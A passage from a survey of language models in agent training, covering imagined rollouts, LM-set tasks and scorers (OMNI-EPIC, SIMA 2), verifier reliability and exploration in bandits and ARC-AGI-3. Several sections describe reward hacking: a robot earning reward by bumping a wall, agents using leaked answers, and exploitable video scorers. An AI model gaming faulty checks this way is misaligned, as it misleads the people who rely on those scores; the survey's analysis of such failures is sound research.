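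A likely reason the policy could learn from such inaccurate games is that it copied a competent player. The orders came from DipNet, an existing program that imitates human players and succeeded 61.0% of the time. Even if an imagined board could not have followed from the previous one, DipNet's orders for it might still be sensible. The language model's errors affected which boards appeared and which games counted as successful, but DipNet chose the orders. Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable to such errors, because an agent that maximises imagined reward tends to favour whatever the model overrates. The Diplomacy experiment did not test this, since its policies learned only by imitation.

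The language model that generated these games had learned from 320,000 recorded moves of the board, about the number in 7,400 full games. When Ni and colleagues started the policy from this model and trained it on 1,000 real games, success reached 59.5% and the average loss of supply centres shrank to 0.04, a better result than any of the mixtures in the table. If records of other people's games are available, teaching the policy to predict them may be more useful than generating new games from them.

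### Imagination for robots

The agents described so far read and write text. A robot's policy usually works with numbers, such as joint angles and the positions of objects, which a language model does not ordinarily produce. *KALM* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model new input layers, which convert states and actions into the model's internal format, and new output layers, which convert the model's output back into numbers.

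Pang and colleagues trained the modified model on recordings from a simulated robot to predict the next state from a state and an action, describe a rollout in words, and generate a rollout for a stated goal. They then gave it a starting state and a goal absent from the recordings. Unlike DreamGym's experience model, it generated the whole rollout, including the actions. For example, a model trained on recordings of the robot moving one ball behind another might generate a rollout in which the robot gathers all five balls together.

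The policy learned from equal amounts of real and imagined data by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recordings and no further practice. On 1,400 new goals in the ball-moving task, it succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 26% for offline reinforcement learning without imagined data. The new goals ranged from familiar tasks described in different words to tasks that required new combinations of movements.

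*ImagineBench* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to five environments, with tasks for robot arms, a running robot and a grid world. On the hardest new tasks, policies trained with imagined rollouts succeeded 35.44% of the time on average, while policies trained on real rollouts of the same tasks reached 64.37%. Success on the hard tasks varied widely between environments and stayed below 10% in three of them.

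The quality of the imagined rollouts in the grid world helps to explain this gap.

| Kind of goal | Rollout matches the goal | Movements are possible | States are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task in new words | 88.0% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| Easy new task | 43.8% | 82.2% | 81.1% |
| Hard new task | 25.8% | 72.9% | 66.8% |

On hard tasks, the model's rollouts often obeyed the rules of the grid world but did not achieve the goal. In one robot task, the arm had to pick up two objects in turn, but the model imagined it picking up both at once. About three quarters of the hard grid-world rollouts were paired with the wrong goal, the same fault as a false description in hindsight relabelling. The same remedy might help, since the model had also learned to describe rollouts and could in principle give each one a goal that it did achieve.

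All of these rollouts came from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, and a newer one might do better. Pang and colleagues suggest other improvements, including using algorithms to filter out unrealistic rollouts and physics simulators to check rollouts. A simulator would catch impossible movements, but anyone with an accurate one can also train the robot in it directly.

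## Can a language model set an agent's tasks and also mark them?

An agent with an accurate simulator still needs tasks to practise and a way to tell whether it has completed them. For most of the agents described so far, people supplied at least one of these, as a list of goals or a program that checks for success. LMA3 did without both, but only in one small text-based kitchen. Nobody can write every task in advance for an agent meant to keep learning in a large world, so some researchers have a language model both set the tasks and decide whether the agent has succeeded.

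### Learnable but boring tasks

An agent can use learning progress to rule out tasks it has mastered or cannot yet do, but in a large world this still leaves too many to practise. Most are trivial variants of one another, such as the different ways the household robot could arrange furniture.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to choose interesting tasks, because people have written a great deal about what they find interesting or boring. The program first gives each task a weight based on the agent's learning progress on it. The language model then reads a description of the environment, the tasks the agent already does well and the other candidates, and predicts which candidates a person would find interesting to learn next. The program multiplies the weight of every task the model labels boring by 0.001, then picks tasks with probability proportional to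 their weights.

Suppose "collect seven pieces of wood" has a learning progress of 0.30 and "make a stone pickaxe" has 0.10 (the numbers are illustrative). If learning progress alone set the task weights, the agent would practise collecting wood three times as often as making the pickaxe. If the language model labels collecting wood as boring, that task's weight drops to 0.0003, and the agent practises making the pickaxe more than 99% of the time.

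Zhang and colleagues tested this in three environments. The first was a version of Crafter without hunger or enemies. They mixed 15 of the game's achievements, which they considered interesting, with 90 boring tasks that repeated an achievement up to ten times, and added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The second was BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, such as going to a ball and then opening a door. The third was AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, where GPT-4 proposed new ones throughout training. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20% in the first two environments and 60% in the kitchen.

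| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's agent even learned more of the boring tasks in Crafter, although it rarely practised them. This is probably because an agent must be able to mine iron once before it can mine five pieces, and OMNI's agent reached iron sooner. The language model's choices led to almost the same results as those of an oracle that identified the interesting tasks without error.

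The researchers made the boring tasks in the OMNI experiment easy to recognise. Most people could tell that collecting eight pieces of wood is a variant of collecting seven. OMNI kept its advantage when the boring tasks were synonyms ("gather wood") or combinations of two achievements, but these are also recognisable from their wording. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a language model can filter out near-duplicates, and weaker evidence that it can tell which of several different skills is most worth learning.

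OMNI's lead in the kitchen also comes partly from GPT-4 proposing easier tasks. The two other methods drew their new tasks at random, and most of these were too hard. Zhang and colleagues expect that a model's judgments of what is interesting would become unreliable if a task generator were trained to satisfy them, and they suggest updating the model with human feedback.

### OMNI-EPIC: a new world for every task

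GPT-4 could only propose tasks involving objects already in the kitchen. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has the language model create the environment as well. The agent is a simulated R2D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, which can drive, turn and jump. The system repeats six steps.

1. An archive stores every task that agents have learned or failed to learn, both in words and as code. It starts with three tasks that the researchers supplied.
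2. The program picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves similar ones, up to five learned and five failed. Claude 3 Opus reads these and describes a new task in words. The task should be interesting and within the robot's reach.
3. Claude 3 Opus turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code builds the world, calculates the reward, ends the attempt when necessary and checks for success. If the code doesn't run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.
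4. GPT-4o compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive, and the program discards it if GPT-4o finds it uninteresting.
5. An agent trains on the task for two million steps, starting from the policy that learned the most similar task.
6. The success check decides whether the agent has learned the task. After a failure, the language model can revise the code once, for example to simplify the world. If the agent fails again, the task goes into the archive as a failure.

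In one run, agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the model proposed a bridge with both, and the next agent learned to cross it. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing. Agents learned 16 tasks in this run and failed at 6.

Agents learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks when they started from an earlier policy and 36.8% when they started from scratch. The failed tasks in the archive also seem to matter, because without them in the prompt the model proposed similar tasks again and agents learned only 7 tasks. When the prompt didn't ask for learnable tasks, agents learned none. These last two results appear to come from single runs.

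Faldor and colleagues also counted the new tasks that the system created and solved, including only those that a language model classed as interesting. OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than versions without the archive or without the interest filter. The comparison with the unfiltered version is partly circular, because OMNI-EPIC had already used a language model to remove tasks classed as boring.

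### How often the code is wrong

The loop in step 3 removes code that doesn't run, but code that runs can still check the wrong thing. Faldor and colleagues showed 50 people videos of the robot with the task descriptions and asked whether the robot had succeeded. Their answers matched the success check 72.7% of the time. This figure doesn't separate false positives from false negatives, and some of the disagreement may come from people misjudging the videos.

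One of the published programs has a success check that clearly allows false positives. The task is to push a box against a wall two metres high, climb onto the box and jump onto the top of the wall, but the check returns true if the robot touches any part of the wall. The box is one metre wide and the wall is ten metres wide, so the robot can pass the check by driving around the box and bumping into the wall.

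Faldor and colleagues argue that success checks are less exposed to reward hacking than rewards, because the agent doesn't train on them. That is true when only the reward has a fault the agent can learn to exploit. In the wall task, however, the language model treated touching the wall as standing on it in both the reward function and the success check. The reward function gives 10 points each time the robot comes into contact with the wall, so a robot that bumps into it repeatedly can earn a high reward and also pass the check.

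Errors can also make a task impossible as described. In one program, the robot has to clean up a building site by putting bricks, metal and wood into three bins. The code builds each bin as a solid block, so nothing fits inside, and counts a brick as delivered when it touches the block.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found similar problems in websites that language models wrote for agents to practise on. Only 48.6% of the tasks had a solution that ran within a limited number of steps. Agents that trained on these sites learned poorly, because faults in the sites caused many of their failures. Extra rewards for partial progress helped only a little. Checking and repairing the sites before training helped even when the agent received a reward only at the end.

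Checking that an environment runs also doesn't guarantee that its task can be solved. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) generates small machine-learning research projects and accepts each one if a single trial run ends without an error and returns a valid score. GPT-5 then tried each of 555 accepted projects up to 256 times and found no valid solution for 72 (13%). Some of these may be solvable but very hard.

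A faulty check can reward an agent that hasn't solved the task or fail one that has. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) examined a large collection of tasks for agents that type commands into a computer. In some tasks, the agent earned full reward by finding an answer that had leaked into its files. In others, it earned nothing for a correct solution because the reference answer was wrong. A model trained on a random sample from this collection did worse on average than one trained on the researchers' own tasks.

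### SIMA 2: a player, a task setter and a scorer

Programmed success checks like OMNI-EPIC's don't suit most commercial video games, which rarely expose their internal state. Faldor and colleagues (2024) tried using vision-language models as judges and found them too inaccurate. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a Google DeepMind project, used such a model to score an agent's play from video.

The agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast model in Google's Gemini family. It receives video of the screen and an instruction, and controls the keyboard and mouse as a person would. It learned first from recordings of people playing games and from synthetic examples of dialogue and reasoning, then by reinforcement learning on tasks with programmed checks for success. Without this training, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the test tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro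 completed only 7.0%.

SIMA Team also had Gemini Pro instruct the trained agent. Gemini Pro periodically processes the recent video, writes the agent's next instruction and updates a short summary that serves as its memory. Given a diagram of how to build a campfire, the combined system gathered wood and stone, opened the building menu and placed the fire. In another demonstration, a person told it to do the opposite of every later instruction, which requires remembering the first one. These examples show that the arrangement can work, but not how often. Neither model learns from the play.

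For learning, SIMA Team used Gemini in two other roles.

- The task setter looks at the current state of the game and gives the agent an instruction it can probably carry out.
- The scorer watches a video of the attempt and gives it between 0 and 100 points. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.

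The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. SIMA Team chose the rubric's wording by comparing its scores with people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small set of recordings.

They tried the method in ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village, which the agent had never played. The first experiment replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, opening the menu of a workshop and putting out a campfire. The agent scored 50 or more on less than a quarter of the tasks at the start, and on all of them after several rounds of training. Its average score was also higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours.

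### The scorer was also the reward

The agent was trained to raise the same scores used to measure its improvement. Suppose the scorer gives 60 points to any video in which the agent stands beside a campfire when the smoke happens to thin out. An agent that learned to wait for that moment would improve its score as much as one that learned to put out the fire, so the scores alone cannot distinguish the two. SIMA Team describe real new skills, such as finding a rain collector and extinguishing a campfire, so probably not all of the improvement came from exploiting scoring errors.

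The comparison with people has another weakness, because the agent had trained on the rubric and the people had not. The rubric penalizes unnecessary actions, so someone who looks around before picking berries might lose points without being any worse at the game. A more independent test was available, since SIMA Team had tested the original agent with programs that detect success in ASKA from on-screen text.

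The second experiment offers better evidence. The task setter now chose the tasks, with a prompt that favoured skills needed to advance in the game, such as gathering, crafting and building. It also received the scorer's results and could give the agent more practice on its weaknesses. The agent struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which differs from those in its training games, but eventually learned to use it. A person then guided the trained agent through the early part of the game with step-by-step instructions. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

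The game determines whether a shelter exists, so a lenient scorer could not have produced this result. The evidence is still limited because it comes from one game, and a person decided what the agent should do next. The test therefore measures whether the agent could carry out useful instructions, not whether it could plan its own progress. The agent had also learned from many hours of human play in other games, and only its experience of ASKA was generated by the agent itself.

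In the third experiment, SIMA Team also used Genie 3 to generate the worlds, with photorealistic city scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks were to find something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom. After training in the cities, the agent's scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the nature tasks.

This is evidence that the agent didn't simply memorise the training scenes, but it is weaker evidence that the scores were right, because the same Gemini scorer apparently marked the test too. If the scorer wrongly gave high marks to some behaviour in a city, it could do the same in a forest. Genie 3 also has no game state that a program could check, so an independent test would need people or another model to watch the videos.

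Scoring errors do more harm when the task setter also uses the scores. If the scorer wrongly passes a skill, the agent receives reward for the wrong behaviour, and the task setter may also stop setting tasks that practise that skill.

### Shared blind spots

When one model both sets and marks a task, it may misinterpret the task in the same way each time. The agent then learns the wrong task, and nothing inside the system reveals the error. The model may also never set the tasks that would expose the error. This concern applies to OMNI-EPIC's success checks, to SIMA 2, and to DreamGym, whose experience model writes tasks and decides whether the agent has completed them.

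Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) studied the problem in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* by giving a model a known misunderstanding. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to read "at most" as "less than". In the list 3, 5, 7, 7, 9, four numbers are at most 7, but the altered model counts two. The model then taught itself in rounds of four steps.

1. It writes a task in one sentence, along with a program that carries it out.
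2. The computer runs the program, and the output becomes the answer key.
3. The model attempts the task eight times, seeing only the sentence and the input.
4. If between one and seven attempts match the key, the model trains on some of the matching ones.

At the start of one run, the key contained the misunderstanding in all 431 tasks of this type that the researchers could check. After three rounds, the model gave the true answer to test questions at most 3% of the time. When an unaltered copy of the model wrote the program for the key, the rate was 23% to 58% over four runs, and 88% in one run that continued for six rounds.

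The first version was almost guaranteed to fail, as Chauhan and colleagues point out, because running a program cannot reveal that it does the wrong thing. Running programs did help with another kind of error. Python rounds 54.5 to the nearest even number, 54, but before any alteration Qwen3 usually answered 55. Running the model's own programs reduced the rates of this error and a similar one from 61% and 41% to between 4% and 19%. Execution can therefore correct a model's mistakes about how a program behaves, but not its mistakes about what the task means. Similarly, OMNI-EPIC's physics simulator would correct a wrong guess about whether a box tips over, but it cannot determine whether touching a wall should count as standing on it.

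A correct key did not always help. The researchers also tried to teach the model to count from zero when asked for, say, the third smallest number in a list. The unaltered copy supplied the right key for 395 of 428 such tasks, but the model almost never produced the right answer, so the filter in step 4 discarded nearly all the tasks. The error barely changed in one run of six rounds. This is the sparse-reward problem again, since a marker has nothing to reward if the agent never succeeds.

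The task setter's blind spots were just as persistent. As the altered model learned what "at most" meant, it began sometimes counting the next number above the limit when the limit itself was not in the list. By the third round, it counted too many numbers in 18% to 38% of its answers to such questions. Tasks of this kind would have exposed the error, but the altered model had almost never written one. When Chauhan and colleagues explicitly asked for them, it produced none in 2,061 tasks, while 27% of the unaltered model's tasks were of the kind requested.

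The researchers knew that the unaltered copy did not share the planted error, so their results are an upper limit on what a second model can do. In practice, nobody knows in advance which model has which misunderstanding, and different models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On four-option questions, random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common.

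Using a separate marker still seems better than having a model mark its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. A model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written it. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each answer was.

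### Is marking easier than doing?

The usual reply to these concerns is that recognising a good result is easier than producing one, so a marker can be useful even if it comes from the same model as the agent. Faldor and colleagues give this as one reason for their interest filter. SIMA 2 is a favourable case because playing a game requires fast, precise control and watching one doesn't. Gemini Pro could complete few of the tasks as a player, but it may still be able to tell whether, for example, a fire is out.

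Training can also make a language model better at marking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained language models to check their own solutions to reasoning problems. Even small models became much more accurate at this, and they also got better at checking another model's solutions.

Training on an agent's own attempts can work well when there is a reliable way to check them. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes PEAR, a system that trained a 27-billion-parameter model to control a simulated robot using only rewards for completed tasks, without demonstrations. The model's success rate on LIBERO, a standard set of such tasks, rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. On new tasks in familiar scenes, it succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 0.75% for a well-known model trained on demonstrations. These results support learning from checked attempts, but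 they don't show that a language model's own judgement would be a good enough check.

Marking an answer may not be reliably easier than producing one. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes evidence that models are often no better at choosing among their own answers than at giving a good answer in the first place. A model may correct an error in a user's message but miss the same error in its own.

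The two abilities also seem to weaken together. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gave models flawed responses to repair, then had them judge pairs of repaired versions, one made with a user's feedback and one without. A large model preferred the version made with feedback 87.7% of the time when it could repair the response by itself, and 72.2% of the time when it needed the feedback. The lower figure is still much better than chance, but an agent that is learning something new most needs a marker on these harder requests.

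A marker that is good enough at first may become inadequate as the agent improves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) used one fixed marker to check increasingly capable models. The marker missed a larger share of the stronger models' errors because those errors were subtler. This can happen even if the marker and the agent share no misunderstandings. An agent like SIMA 2, which improves over many rounds while its scorer stays the same, could run into this problem.

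Writing a check in advance is harder than judging a single attempt, because the check has to accept every valid solution and reject everything else. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 language models write checks for 222 tasks, such as changing a customer's booking or fixing a bug, and ran the checks on 4,993 solutions that the models had not seen. Depending on the model, the checks accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, accepting 67.4% and rejecting 94.6%.

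These checks were therefore much more likely to withhold a deserved reward than to give an undeserved one, the opposite of the fault in OMNI-EPIC's wall task. Most of the wrongly rejected solutions that Yin and colleagues analysed were for tasks whose checks rejected every solution. An agent would learn nothing from training on such a task, and the system might treat the task as too hard.

The models could test their checks before submitting them, but their test solutions often contained the same mistaken assumptions as the checks. For a task about a bank card, GPT-6 Astra left an operation that the instructions allowed off its list of permitted operations. Its test solution did not use that operation, so the test could not reveal the omission, and the finished check rejected all nine valid solutions.

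A model can avoid some of these errors by carrying out the task before writing the check. For a task about exchanging a customer's purchase, Claude Opus 4.8 made the exchange itself and based its check on the result. That check accepted all nine valid solutions. When the same model ran in different software, it never completed the exchange, and its check accepted none of the nine. Both checks rejected all eight invalid solutions, so testing them only on invalid solutions would not have revealed the difference.

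## Does an agent that is itself a language model explore well?

In most of the systems so far, a language model advises a separate policy. A language model can also be the policy, as in DreamGym and SIMA 2, where it reads the observation and writes the next action. Such an agent starts with a lot of general knowledge but still has to discover what is specific to its environment.

### Settling too early

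The simplest test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. Suppose an agent can play two machines. Machine A gives 1 point with probability 0.6 and machine B with probability 0.4, but the agent doesn't know these probabilities and learns only about the machine it plays. Exploitation means playing the machine that has given the most points per play so far. Exploration means playing another one to learn more about it, which may earn fewer points now.

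Suppose the agent tries each machine once and from then on always plays the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, A gives nothing on its first play and B gives a point. A's average is then 0 and B's always stays above 0, so the agent never plays A again. Its regret, the expected reward it has lost compared with always playing the best machine, then grows by 0.2 points with every play, which researchers call linear regret. A good explorer's regret grows more and more slowly.

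Two classic algorithms avoid this trap. UCB (upper confidence bound) plays the machine with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays of that machine. If the agent has played A once and B nine times, the second term is 2.15 for A and 0.72 for B, so the agent returns to A even if B has paid every time. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each machine's payout rate, draws one value from each distribution and plays the machine with the highest draw. After the unlucky start above, it would still choose A one time in six.

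### GPT-4 and the five buttons

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a five-button bandit problem in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompt described the problem and listed all earlier choices and rewards. GPT-4 was run 20 times with a basic prompt, for 500 rounds each time. In more than 60% of those runs, it chose the best button only a handful of times and then never again. A few other versions failed in the opposite way, still choosing all five buttons about equally often at the end.

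The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and the average reward from each. In 3% of its 200-round runs, it never pressed the best button in the second half. The rate was 12% when the prompt gave the raw history instead of the summary, and 47% for an algorithm that only exploits.

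A short test can hide such failures. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than Thompson sampling, although it abandoned the best button in five of its ten runs. In the other five, it found the best button early and kept choosing it.

A program can easily summarise the history of five buttons. But in a game like Crafter, the agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so a program can't give it a simple table of averages.

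### Using evidence and gathering it

Later tests separated the two skills that a bandit task combines, exploration and exploitation. To test exploitation, Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, gave models a finished history and asked only which of five arms had the best average reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose wrongly, especially with long histories, and these errors partly explain their failures in the full task. GPT-5-mini was right every time, without a summary of the history.

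The models still struggled with harder problems, in which the best action also depended on the situation. All of them did worse than linear regression, a simple statistical method that fits a straight-line relationship, even on a text-based puzzle whose rewards did not follow a straight line. On that puzzle, regression chose the best action about 70% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did significantly worse.

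In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured how well models gather evidence. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and the other three do so 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, during which some buttons are temporarily unavailable, and then names the unusual one. Only the final answer counts. The best strategy is to press, in each round, the available button that currently seems most likely to be the unusual one.

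A perfect player succeeds in 67.8% of games. People averaged about 61%, and the best language models did about as well. Guiomar and colleagues split each player's shortfall into the loss from pressing uninformative buttons and the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion. Longer reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from uninformative presses by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at gathering evidence.

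General knowledge can also stop a model from exploring. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three arms, each with a fixed reward, so trying each once was enough to find the best. The experiment varied only the arms' labels. The table gives regret as a share of the worst possible regret, in a version where the agent recommends clothes. UCB, which does not use the labels, had a regret of 0.15.

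| Labels on the three arms | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", in the true order | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| The same words, with highest and lowest swapped | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

With the swapped labels, OLMo chose the worst arm every time. Gemini mostly tested the arms regardless of their labels, but its regret rose to 0.56 when misleading labels drew on its general knowledge of the subject. Each condition had only ten runs. A warning about misleading labels and an instruction to explore, given together, usually helped when the labels were wrong and usually hurt when they were right. ELLM relies on the same kind of knowledge when it suggests chopping a tree, so its usefulness also depends on how well the names in a game match what the objects do.

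The models also reacted to the sign of the reward. Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 points from every reward. This doesn't change which arm is best, but the models explored more. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to try another arm after a negative reward than after a positive one.

### Posterior sampling with three language models

An agent's designer can also have an algorithm, rather than the language model, decide when to explore. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) used posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling from single choices to whole episodes. The agent keeps beliefs about its environment, draws one hypothesis from them, acts for an episode as if the hypothesis were true, and then updates its beliefs. Arumugam and Griffiths wrote the beliefs as text instead of the classic version's probability tables,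 and used three language models to draw hypotheses, act and update the beliefs.

One of their tasks is a lock that opens with a code of three different digits. Suppose the code is 4-7-1. The first episode could run as follows.

1. The initial text gives all 720 possible codes the same probability.
2. The first model reads this text and proposes one code that fits it, such as 4-1-9.
3. The second model enters 4, 1 and 9. The lock reports that 4 is in the right place, 1 belongs somewhere else and 9 is not in the code.
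4. The third model rewrites the beliefs. The first digit is 4 and the last must be 1, which leaves seven possible digits for the middle.

The first episode has reduced the possible codes from 720 to 7. In the second episode, the first model proposes one of the remaining codes, and the cycle repeats. Exploration comes from the random draw, not from an instruction in any of the three prompts. The draw varies a great deal while the beliefs are vague and hardly at all once they are precise.

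Arumugam and Griffiths compared this agent with three other language-model agents. Reflexion writes advice for itself after each episode, in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) puts past episodes into the prompt, and in-context policy iteration (ICPI) predicts the results of possible actions before choosing one. The table gives the results for posterior sampling with GPT-4o unless it names another model.

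| Task | Episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five-armed bandit (60% against 40%) | 100 | Less regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, with the right setting |
| Finding the cause of a customer's problem | 20 | Far ahead of the other agents if the initial beliefs include the true cause |
| Combination lock | 8 | Least regret of the four agents |
| Wordle, with a secret five-letter word | 6 | Least regret of the four agents |
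| Swimming up a river with three positions | 35 | Nearly linear regret, but about as good as the classic algorithm with o1-mini |

In Wordle, posterior sampling with GPT-4o did about as well as the best rival agent with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. ICPI never earned a reward in either guessing game, so it had no successes to learn from. Reflexion's early advice was often just to try untested digits or letters, without a plan for doing so.

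The bandit result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of 1 or less, the first model often named the button with the most successes as the best, and the agent behaved as if it only exploited. Raising the temperature to 1.2 corrected this. The comparison used only 20 runs of 100 rounds, so it is weak evidence that the agent beats Thompson sampling in general.

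The customer-service result also depended on help from the researchers. GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes and sometimes left out the right one. When that happened, the agent could not recover and lost its lead over the others. The researchers solved this by giving GPT-4o the true cause to include in the list.

The river task exposed more serious weaknesses. Swimming downstream earns 0.005 points. An attempt to swim upstream succeeds 35% of the time, but reaching the far end earns 1 point. GPT-4o sometimes misread its own table of probabilities or dropped an entry while updating it. It also often chose badly even when the hypothesis it was acting on was accurate. The reasoning model o1-mini overcame these problems when the river had three positions, but with four its regret again grew linearly. It kept assigning some probability to movements that never happen, and it failed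 to take the large reward upstream into account. The algorithm handled exploration, but its results still depended on how well the models could keep records and plan.

Posterior sampling itself can waste time, since it tries only codes that could be correct. After the first episode above, each new guess has the form 4-?-1 and tests one digit, so opening the lock could take all eight episodes. Entering 0-2-3 cannot open the lock, but it tests three digits at once. A second guess of this kind would settle the matter, and the lock would open in the fourth episode at the latest. Arumugam and Griffiths built a variant that can make such guesses. Before each action, language models estimate how much reward it would sacrifice and how much information it would provide. The agent then chooses among actions to minimise

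(expected regret)² / information gained

This variant solved the lock with less regret than posterior sampling.

### Strategies before actions

Posterior sampling leaves the language models' weights unchanged, but training a language-model agent by reinforcement learning changes them and raises a different exploration problem. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the action in this kind of training is the next token, and that all the randomness comes from how the model samples tokens. A pretrained model mostly produces a few likely outputs. If none of them solves a task, every attempt fails, and an algorithm such as GRPO has nothing to learn from.

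Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more varied attempts. If there are only two options and one has a 10% probability at a temperature of 1, its probability is 14% at 1.2 and 4% at 0.7. But different tokens often lead to the same outcome. For example, an agent operating a phone may tap slightly different points on the same button.

In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a short strategy before each action. The agent explores by varying this strategy.

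- Mixed temperature: the model writes the strategy at a high temperature, usually 1.2, and the action at a lower one, usually 0.7. The plans therefore differ, but the agent carries out each one carefully.
- Reflection: in about a quarter of training attempts, the prompt includes a strategy that failed earlier on the same task and asks for a critique and a better one. Less often in most tasks, it includes a successful strategy as inspiration.

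In one phone task, the agent had to change a new file's type from .md to .txt, which requires opening a menu. In 16 samples, the ordinary agent tapped slightly different points on the file's name. With varied strategies, the taps spread across the dialogue box, and one opened the menu.

On a set of difficult programming problems, the method learned to solve some that the original 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 2,048 independent attempts. The original model solved 69% of the problems at least once, and doubling the number of attempts no longer helped. Training with strategies reached a 73% success rate on a single attempt, compared with 64% for the best of the other training methods. To average 73%, the agent must solve at least 73% of the problems some of the time, so these must include some that the original model never solved. Reflection let the agent learn from earlier errors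 and failed tests, which independent attempts do not allow.

The improvement carried over to tasks outside the training set.

| New tasks | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with varied strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Operating a phone | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Tidying a simulated home | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Using apps through code | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

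Szot and colleagues also instructed the model trained with plain GRPO to write a strategy first, so that step explains little of this gain. Removing either the mixed temperature or the reflection made the results worse, and failed strategies were more useful than successful ones. A novelty bonus based on random network distillation did worse than plain GRPO on the programming problems. The bonus rewarded unusual text, but programs that look different can fail the same tests. The method also needs a model that can plan. An agent with 600 million parameters solved almost none of the hardest problems, whether or not it used the method.

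### Direct play on ARC-AGI-3

The strongest models have improved quickly at exploring unfamiliar games. On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that designs reasoning tests, announced ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that start without instructions. The agent has to work out the controls, rules and goal by acting. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Claude Opus 4.8 later took the lead with 1.5%, as ARC Prize reported in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

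In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

These scores come from the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In a second set-up, an adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and the test cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, also with an adapter. Much of the model's weakness in the standard set-up therefore came from lacking memory of its own earlier work. Similarly, GPT-4 explored well in the bandit test only when it had a summary of its history.

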